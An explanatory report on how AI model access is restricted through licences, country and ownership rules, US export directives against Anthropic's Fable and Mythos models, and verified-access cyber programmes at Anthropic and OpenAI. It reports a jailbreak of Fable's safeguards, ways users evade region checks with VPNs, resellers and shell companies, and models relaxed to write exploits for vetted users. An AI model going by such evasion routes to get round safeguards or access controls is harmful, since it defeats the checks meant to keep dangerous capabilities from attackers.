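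A user can come to need an agreement without changing how it uses the model. If a large cloud company bought the start-up, the buyer's revenue would count towards the K3 limit and the app would then need an agreement. Many universities have revenues far above $20 million, so one that opened an Ergo endpoint to outside researchers might need Amazon's agreement even if it charged nothing.

### The LLaMA leak

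Meta announced the first LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. Researchers applied through a form, and Meta decided case by case whether to send them the weights. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan, which let anyone download LLaMA without applying.

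Meta kept approving applicants and sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the files or helped people download them. The notices removed some copies, but not those circulating over BitTorrent.

The licence still bound the approved researchers, since they had agreed to it. People who used the torrent had not agreed to it, so Meta could rely only on copyright against them, and it was doubtful whether Meta had any copyright in the weights.

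Even so, the licence still affected people who wanted to comply with it. In March 2023 a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca and allowed only academic use. The group's reasons included LLaMA's non-commercial licence and the terms of OpenAI, whose model had produced the training examples. Those terms forbade using the answers to develop competing models. The team behind another chatbot, Vicuna, at first published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's, so users had to obtain the original weights elsewhere. Other groups trained similar models from scratch and released them under Apache 2.0, largely so that businesses could use them.

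The licence kept LLaMA out of many commercial products for the few months until Llama 2 replaced it, but did nothing to stop people from misusing the model in private.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that many of these terms may be legally worthless. A copyright licence gives permission for something that would otherwise be illegal, such as copying a program. Someone who breaks the conditions loses the permission, and the owner can sue for infringement. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for open-source software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

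That software had human authors, but an automatic process sets the weights, the numbers in a trained model, and American copyright law protects only what people create. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, nobody needs permission to copy them, and breaking the licence does not infringe copyright. Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect most weights or most of what models write.

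A developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Many developers try to get round this in their licences. Under NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement (2026), for example, anyone who uses, changes or distributes the model accepts the terms. A court might doubt that someone who received the file from a friend and never saw the agreement had accepted it.

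Federal law can also defeat a contract claim that would recreate copyright where none exists. The lyrics site Genius lost a case against Google on this ground in 2022. Genius claimed that Google had breached its terms by copying lyrics from its site, but Genius did not own the copyright in the songs. A developer suing over weights that nobody holds copyright in could lose for the same reason. Henderson and Lemley think that laws against hacking and breaking digital locks offer little more help, because it is hard to describe downloading a public file as breaking in.

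Lemley and Henderson expect bans on building competing models to be even harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses. They also see "a certain hypocrisy" in AI companies that claim they may train on the public's data without permission but try to stop others from training on theirs. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions"* (2025) quotes this passage.

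The best reply to doubts about enforcement is that licence terms can change behaviour without a lawsuit. The Stanford group followed Meta's licence although Meta was unlikely to sue a university. A company has more reason to be careful, since its investors and customers will want to know that it has the right to use the model it depends on. Moonshot's revenue clause targets cloud companies, which are easy to find, have money to pay damages and may want Moonshot's help with the next model. The law is also not fully settled. A court could decide that the choices engineers make in training a model are creative enough for copyright to protect its weights, and the European Union has a separate right in databases that might cover them.

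This reply is convincing for commercial terms but weak for bans on misuse. A fraudster running a model at home has no investors to reassure, and the developer would have to find the fraudster before it could sue. Even with a valid contract, it might recover little, because the victims suffered the loss rather than the developer. So licences are better at making large companies pay than at preventing harm, although developers tend to present them to policymakers as protection against misuse.

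### What happens to the terms downstream

If licences worked mainly because people respected them, their terms should survive when someone builds on a model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. In April 2025 they collected the details of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face. They then searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for Python code that mentioned any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They excluded code that only named a model in a comment by checking that each program ran the model, which left 136,375 software projects using 6,999 models.

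They then compared each model's licence with that of the software built on it. In 35.5% of the links between a model and a software project, the software came under permissive terms that dropped restrictions in the model's licence. Where the model had a special AI licence, a group that includes licences with conduct rules, the software had the same type of licence in only 0.4% of links. For non-commercial licences, the figure was 6.7%.

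Restrictions also disappear as models are fine-tuned into new ones. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of fine-tuned models on Hugging Face and counted 162 types of licence. When a fine-tuned model's licence differed from its parent's, the change was usually from a restrictive licence, such as Llama's or Google's Gemma licence, to a permissive or other open-source one.

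These figures probably overstate how often people break the rules. Many GitHub projects contain only code that downloads a model from Hugging Face when run. The programmer owns that code and can put an MIT licence on it without relicensing the model, whose terms still apply to anyone who downloads it. Jewitt and colleagues note that AI licences commonly require an application to include a copy of the original terms, even if its code has a different licence. Whether this requirement covers code that only downloads the model depends on the licence's wording.

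The study is stronger evidence that people overlook the terms. Someone who finds an MIT licence on a project has little reason to suspect that the model inside it has a list of banned uses. Most of the licence conflicts look like carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues built a tool that suggests a compatible licence, and it found one for 86.4% of the conflicts in software. A warning on GitHub when a programmer picks a licence might therefore help more than stricter wording.

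### Enforcement so far

Henderson and Lemley found many violations but almost no enforcement. Some companies had suspended accounts, but when they wrote their article, no developer had gone to court for damages or for an order to stop someone breaking its terms. Henderson and Lemley suspect developers have good reason not to sue, because a company that lost would show others that they could ignore its licence.

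The limited enforcement so far has mostly gone through the sites that host models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the clearest case apart from Meta's notices over LLaMA. In 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face removed models relating to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, including one called "XiJinPing Singing". Its staff cited Section 4 of the underlying project's licence to explain a takedown. Hugging Face at first withheld the complainant's identity. After journalists reported on the research, it released part of the request and attributed it to the rights holder.

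This shows that a company can use a licence to remove a model without a court deciding whether the licence is valid. It also shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies, since they can use a conduct rule written to prevent abuse to take down political satire. Hugging Face had listed only ten takedown requests from governments and industry by November 2023, so such cases were rare.

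Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban those directly. They accept that this would leave developers with fewer tools against misuse, but they think unenforceable terms already discourage honest research and competition. Newman and Sawicki (2026) propose in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* that the law should void problematic terms and penalise companies that include many unenforceable ones. This would help because, if the question is left to the courts, a cautious researcher may obey an unenforceable clause for years before anyone challenges it.

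California, by contrast, relies on licence terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires large developers to make their licensees keep a model's ability to mark content as AI-generated. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours. If the licensee holds the weights and keeps using them, the developer would have to persuade a court that the licence was enforceable.

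## Geographic and nationality rules

A developer that runs its own model can refuse users because of their country without going to court. Four kinds of rule restrict access by geography or nationality, and each depends on a different fact. A company's country list depends on where the user is, while a regional exclusion in a licence depends on where the licensee lives or has its main office. Hosting and data-location rules depend on where the machines are. A government ban on foreigners depends on citizenship and residence, so it applies to people wherever they go.

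### Country lists and ownership rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the places where people may use their services. Neither list includes China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) gives legal, regulatory and security risks as the company's reasons for leaving places out.

A developer can use someone's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to estimate their location, and can compare this with the billing address on their payment card. Anthropic limits the Claude app to customers who are physically in a supported region. When a card fails, Anthropic advises the customer to check that the card's billing address matches their country.

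People can get round both checks. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through another country, so the developer sees an IP address from there. A reseller in a supported country can open an account with a local card and sell access to people elsewhere, and the developer sees only one customer with heavy use. *The Fable Fiasco*, a critique from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, adds that an authorised user can forward the answers to someone else.

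OpenAI's experience in China shows that a country list does little on its own and covers only the sales channel of the company that applies it. OpenAI had never offered its API in China, yet in June 2024 it warned developers there that it would start blocking their traffic the following month. Microsoft, which sold the same models through its Azure cloud, said that its service for eligible Chinese customers had not changed.

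Until September 2025, a Chinese company could also comply with the list by using Claude through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore. Anthropic then began refusing any company that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region, wherever the customer operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that an office abroad does not free them from this pressure.

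The US government applies the same idea to chips. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes May 2026 guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even if the recipient is elsewhere. Under a January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026), applicants for certain chip licences must also list remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, China, Russia or six other places.

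To apply an ownership rule, a seller has to find out who owns the customer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommend specialised software that searches corporate filings for links to restricted companies. They rate these checks as moderately effective. The checks can reveal concealed owners before a sale, but they cannot monitor what the customer does afterwards. Companies can also conceal their ownership with forged documents and obscure corporate structures.

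Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Members of the group allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with fake serial-number stickers, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An inspector can at least visit a data centre and test whether the machines work, but an AI company has nothing comparable to inspect when a customer opens an account through a shell company.

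### Regions that a licence excludes

A developer that publishes weights cannot check IP addresses each time someone uses them, so it writes its regional limits into the licence. Meta's policy for Llama 4, a 2025 open-weight model that reads text and images, grants no rights to people who live in the European Union or to companies with their main place of business there. Meta blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation when it first held back models of this kind in 2024. The Chinese company Tencent excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences of several of its Hunyuan models, and the exclusion also covers the models' outputs.

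Meta's European exclusion does not apply to people who use a finished product. A company in Texas can build an app on Llama 4 and sell it to customers in Paris, but a company in Paris cannot build the same app. The exclusion therefore affects European developers more than European consumers. It also prevents European universities from studying the model under licence, although their results might be useful to Meta.

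The main check is a form on the download page, where applicants state their country. Anyone can give a false answer or find a copy another user has uploaded. Like other licence terms, the exclusion therefore mainly affects companies that want to stay within the law. That may be enough for Meta, whose stated concern was regulation.

### Where a model runs and where its data stays

Some governments regulate where data is kept, which can determine where a company may run a model. Since 2018, India's central bank has required payment companies to store their transaction data only in India. They may process a payment abroad, but must bring the data back and delete the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner.

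Suppose an Indian payment company wants to use a model to look for fraud in its transactions. The company would probably break the rule on payment records if the model were hosted abroad and the provider kept the traffic there for 30 days, which is how long Anthropic keeps traffic from Claude Fable. To comply, it would need a provider that runs the model and stores the records in India, or an open-weight model it could run itself. The rule can therefore keep a company from using a model that the developer is willing to sell it.

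Customers usually comply by choosing a data-centre region when they set up a cloud service, but data can still leave that region. Some cloud services send requests to another region when the nearest one is busy, and support staff in another country may be able to read the logs. Local hosting also leaves control with the foreign company that owns or runs the model. When Anthropic withdrew two Claude models in June 2026, customers who used them through data centres outside the United States lost access too.

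### The AI Diffusion Rule and the June 2026 directive

American export controls on AI were almost entirely about chips until January 2025. In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not on open weights.

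The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. The Commerce Department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. The government had therefore abandoned its only general rule on exporting AI models by the summer of 2026, but BIS did not formally remove the control on weights until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

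Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed a licence to export either model anywhere or to give any "foreign person" access to it, wherever they were. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report on the letter, adds that he threatened civil and criminal penalties.

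Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, but people on work visas do. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that restricting them might shut out some of the researchers who could fix the problem that worried the government.

The table applies the order and three of the other rules to the same four users.

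| User | Country list | Ownership rule | Llama 4 licence | June directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British engineer on a work visa in San Francisco | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| American citizen visiting Shanghai | Barred | Allowed | Allowed | Probably barred, since use in China might count as an export |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Allowed | Barred | Allowed | Barred |
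| Start-up in Paris | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Barred |

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows roughly where a person is, but not their citizenship. Anthropic could have asked for passports, but it would have had to check them for hundreds of millions of users.

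Checking passports would not have been enough for business customers either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that a company's internal tools and automated agents can send requests to a model on behalf of foreign staff. Anthropic would see the company's API key but not which employee had made the request. Each customer would have had to find all of its software that used Fable and block its foreign staff from using it.

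Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June but reserved the right to reimpose them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity.

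Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Mythos returned only to approved American organisations at first, and Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to the rest of its partners, including those abroad.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Rozenshtein summarises an account of the government's reasons given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak was serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

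Anthropic described the same report very differently. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from the previous year.

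This is a strong reply on marginal risk, because a criminal could get the same help from Kimi. Anthropic ran the comparison and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so the government could repeat the test.

The reply is less convincing about what the jailbreak might lead to. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model, and Fable is the same model with safeguards. Officials could reasonably worry that one small gap in those safeguards meant there were larger ones. According to Anthropic, testers had spent thousands of hours by the time of the order without finding a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of attacks, though the company still expected someone to find one eventually. Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique.

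Even if the government was right about the danger, restricting access by nationality was a poor way to deal with it. The order would have left American criminals with access, and a jailbreak works equally well for them. An American user could also pass the answers to anyone abroad. If the safeguards were inadequate, the government had reason to restrict Fable for everyone until Anthropic improved them, but otherwise it had little reason to exclude foreign users such as a hospital in Canada.

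In July, BIS Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler defended the decision before a House committee. He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that no other department had reviewed it, because the law did not require a review. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of public rules that apply to everyone.

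*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) collected responses from outside critics, who mostly agreed that the order made little sense but gave different reasons. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, could not see why a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would stop the British from using a chatbot. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus partly blamed Anthropic for promoting Mythos as too dangerous for general release, which gave officials a reason to treat it as a weapon.

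Several critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on military use of Claude. The lack of similar controls on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 supports this suspicion. But OpenAI also came under pressure, though through a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received. It released its next model, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners at first because the government had asked it to.

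### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect without a public draft or comment period. Commerce has often used them to stop American firms from supplying chips or chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security called the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

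The power to send such letters comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, which is an odd basis for an order that also covered civilians in countries such as Japan. The other fits better, since it allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

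Either way, Commerce would have to show that using a hosted model involves an export. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The company must release the technology itself, and a Claude user never sees the model's weights or code. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS stated that potential access to a technology is not a release.

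Commerce might answer that foreign rivals can copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that BIS does not count giving someone a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can work backwards from the program to something like its source code. The comparison with software is imperfect, because a laboratory can automate distillation on a huge scale. But a rule against distillation would need to limit only bulk use, so a foreign student could still ask a model for help with an essay.

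Rozenshtein thought the government had a plausible case, depending on what it was trying to control. A ban on exporting the weights would be easiest to defend, but since the weights never leave Anthropic's machines, it would affect only the company's foreign employees. A ban on particular outputs might also be lawful, because the regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. A ban on all access would be hardest to defend, because the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those outputs, which was the point in dispute.

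Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the court less reason to rule on the challenge. The next developer to receive such a letter may face the same uncertainty. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models if they ignore the government's voluntary process for sharing new models before release. A company that expects a letter like Anthropic's may not regard that process as voluntary.

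### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require licences when foreigners use controlled technology over a network, as well as when someone ships it to them. At the time, BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

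The House's passage of the bill weakens the legal case for the June order, since the House would hardly have needed to pass it if BIS already had the power. But it doesn't settle the matter, because legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency arguably has. The sponsors of the Senate version, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, wrote only that existing law "does not explicitly address" remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025).

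The Senate had not yet voted on the bill on 30 July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. An earlier version, introduced in 2024, stalled in the Senate. The sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries to train AI. However, the bill lets BIS decide which items to control, so a future administration might also try to apply it to models.

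On 19 November, before the Senate had acted, BIS introduced a rule that covers rented chips by regulating the sale of the hardware. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

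Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power used in export law. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 processors. A Chinese company could run a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on far fewer rented processors, so the rule is more of an obstacle to training frontier models than to using existing ones.

### Who loses access, and who turns to open models

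Geographic and nationality rules have the greatest effect on people who obey them. A Russian criminal may still get access to Claude with a VPN and a borrowed card, but a Russian doctor who respects Anthropic's terms goes without it. Ownership rules also exclude people who pose no obvious threat, such as programmers at a Chinese company's office in Singapore.

The people who lost access in June included some the United States would have wanted to help. Axios reported that losing the two models weakened the cyber defences of American allies. This is a serious drawback for an order meant to prevent cyberattacks, because defenders use these models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. American companies also lost access, though the order was not aimed at them.

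People who cannot use a closed model can often switch to an open one. They do not need a VPN or a false address, and they break no rules unless the licence excludes their region. American export rules also exempt software that its developer has published widely, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. A Chinese company that Anthropic turns away can therefore download an American model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, as well as a Chinese one such as Kimi.

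The June restrictions were too brief to show how many people would switch to open models. Anthropic's older model, Claude Opus 4.8, remained available throughout, so most customers had an easier alternative than setting up an open model. The longer-term effect may be greater. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own. R Street expects other countries to invest in alternatives that the United States cannot turn off. If those alternatives have open weights, American restrictions will have encouraged the release of models that nobody can withdraw.

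A nationality rule can still delay misuse when a closed model can do something dangerous that no open model can. The reported jailbreak of Fable did not meet this condition, because Kimi K2.7, an open model, could do the same work. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, came closer to meeting it, so restricting who could use it was easier to justify.

Yet when the Commerce Department allowed Mythos to return on 26 June, it let foreign nationals at approved organisations use the model too. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick's permission for approved organisations "and their foreign national employees". The British engineer in San Francisco could therefore use Mythos again if her employer was on the list, even though Americans at unlisted employers still had no access.

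## Verified access: one model, different permissions

The British engineer regained access to Mythos through a list that relied on vetting her employer. AI developers now run similar checks themselves, through verification programmes. A developer checks who a customer is and why they want a capability, then relaxes some of the model's safeguards for that customer but keeps them on for everyone else.

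Developers give verified users different permissions because a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code. The request could come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or a criminal who wants to break in, and a safety classifier that blocks the criminal will also block the programmer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models.

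### From application to lifted safeguards

According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a security team applies through a web portal, using the account it will work from, because approval does not carry over to its other accounts. To check identity, Anthropic then asks individuals for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also require a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants also describe their security work, and those who want the more dangerous capabilities must prove that they already do such work.

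On most business accounts, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns the programme to a workspace, a separate area of the company's account with its own list of users. Anthropic then applies the relaxed cyber safeguards to requests from that workspace. Requests from other workspaces, such as one running the company's customer-service chatbot, still get the normal safeguards. The biology safeguards are the same in every workspace because the programme covers only cybersecurity.

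OpenAI lets customers control this more finely. In its coding app, approved users of recent models have to switch on reduced refusals before making a request. If they forget, they get the same refusals as anyone else.

Changing an account's permissions can switch off a classifier, but not the refusals trained into the model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports tests on advanced requests, such as getting past a login or combining several exploits (pieces of code that take advantage of software flaws). GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with the external safeguards removed for verified defenders. OpenAI needed a second set of weights to complete most of these requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version it had trained further for security work, completed 95.0%.

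A developer can also train one model to treat users differently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra can refuse more kinds of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, through which it initially gave the model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. By then, according to Fortune (2026), it had reportedly privately warned senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 significantly more likely.

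Glasswing started with about 50 partners, including large technology, cloud, security and financial firms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no formal application process. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access. In early June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to over 200 companies and governments. It planned to prioritise essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next. New members had to meet strict security requirements.

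When Anthropic announced this expansion, it wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of the model's cyber capabilities, and knew of no other developer that did. About a week later, on 9 June, it released a model of the same class to the public. Anthropic said its safeguards were now strong enough, but acknowledged that they were stricter than ideal and sometimes caught harmless requests. Verified access was meant for professionals whom the safeguards would block by mistake.

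The public version was Claude Fable 5. Glasswing partners got the same model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. If Fable's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt at distillation, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and Anthropic told the user.

Anthropic expected fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions, but a biologist would lose Fable for most professional questions, while someone planning a holiday might never notice the fallback. Fallback protects the public only if the weaker model cannot do the dangerous task either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

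Different users of Mythos can also have different permissions. Glasswing partners received the model with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the same cyber safeguards as the public version.

The government's ban on foreign users interrupted access to both models three days after launch. When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it relaxed the rules for ordinary users. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable could now look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses) still went to an Opus model, as did requests to search compiled programs for flaws. In biology, the new safeguards let through more of the elementary and medical questions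 but still redirected professional research.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November and again shared one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most Claude apps send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. API customers have to configure the fallback themselves. Anthropic probably uses the older Opus for cybersecurity because Opus 5 has similar restrictions. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Opus 5 also sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 did.

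People whose legitimate work Fable redirects can now apply to one of two programmes. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs security teams to the Cyber Verification Program and biologists to the Life Sciences Verification Program. The life sciences programme was narrower at first, and R&D World described it as invitation-only when Anthropic, in partnership with the US government, started admitting selected American organisations.

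### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started earlier and offered access more widely. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Individuals could get access by passing an automated identity check, while researchers and teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only level.

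On 14 April, a week after Glasswing launched, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted this with Anthropic's approach and reported that about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview.

Those numbers exaggerate the contrast. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that ordinary members got existing models with fewer obstacles to security work. Only the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI initially limited that model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. A fairer comparison with Glasswing would count only the users of GPT-5.4-Cyber.

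In May, OpenAI gave a limited group of critical infrastructure defenders a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. It had trained this model mainly to be more permissive, so it did not expect it to be much more skilled than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the three levels of access. In its example, a user asks for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

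The user then asks to try the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses, even with trusted access, and offers to help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a tool for the attack and tests it on a local server. Nothing in the example request shows that the user has permission to attack the website. OpenAI is relying on its earlier vetting and the user's promise to stay within the law.

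In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme under the name Daybreak, with a Blue tier for most defensive work and a Red tier for advanced research and attack testing. It also introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, partly because security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing requests. That earlier model completed only 57.3% of the advanced test requests.

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was the first OpenAI model to reach what the company calls the Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it first to some cybersecurity customers, then to other paying customers, and gave no access to people on the free and cheapest plans, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

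Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI initially limited Astra's first users to defensive tasks such as reviewing code and blocked the model from creating exploits. Trusted users were to get more advanced functions later. OpenAI was therefore deciding separately who could use Astra and what they could do with it.

### The tiers in force in late 2026

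The table shows the cyber tiers that Anthropic and OpenAI now offer above ordinary access.

| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply | Newest models with relaxed safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Mythos 5.2 |
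| Anthropic Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, code review, checking that repairs work | Organisations and individuals | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Advanced security testing and vulnerability research | Organisations | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

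Independent researchers now get more from Anthropic than from OpenAI, at least in their choice of model. A researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, while one with Daybreak Blue gets GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards. OpenAI has also tightened access to its higher tier, Daybreak Red. In August it said that approved individuals could have access, but it no longer accepts applications from individuals, although a few may have access as exceptions.

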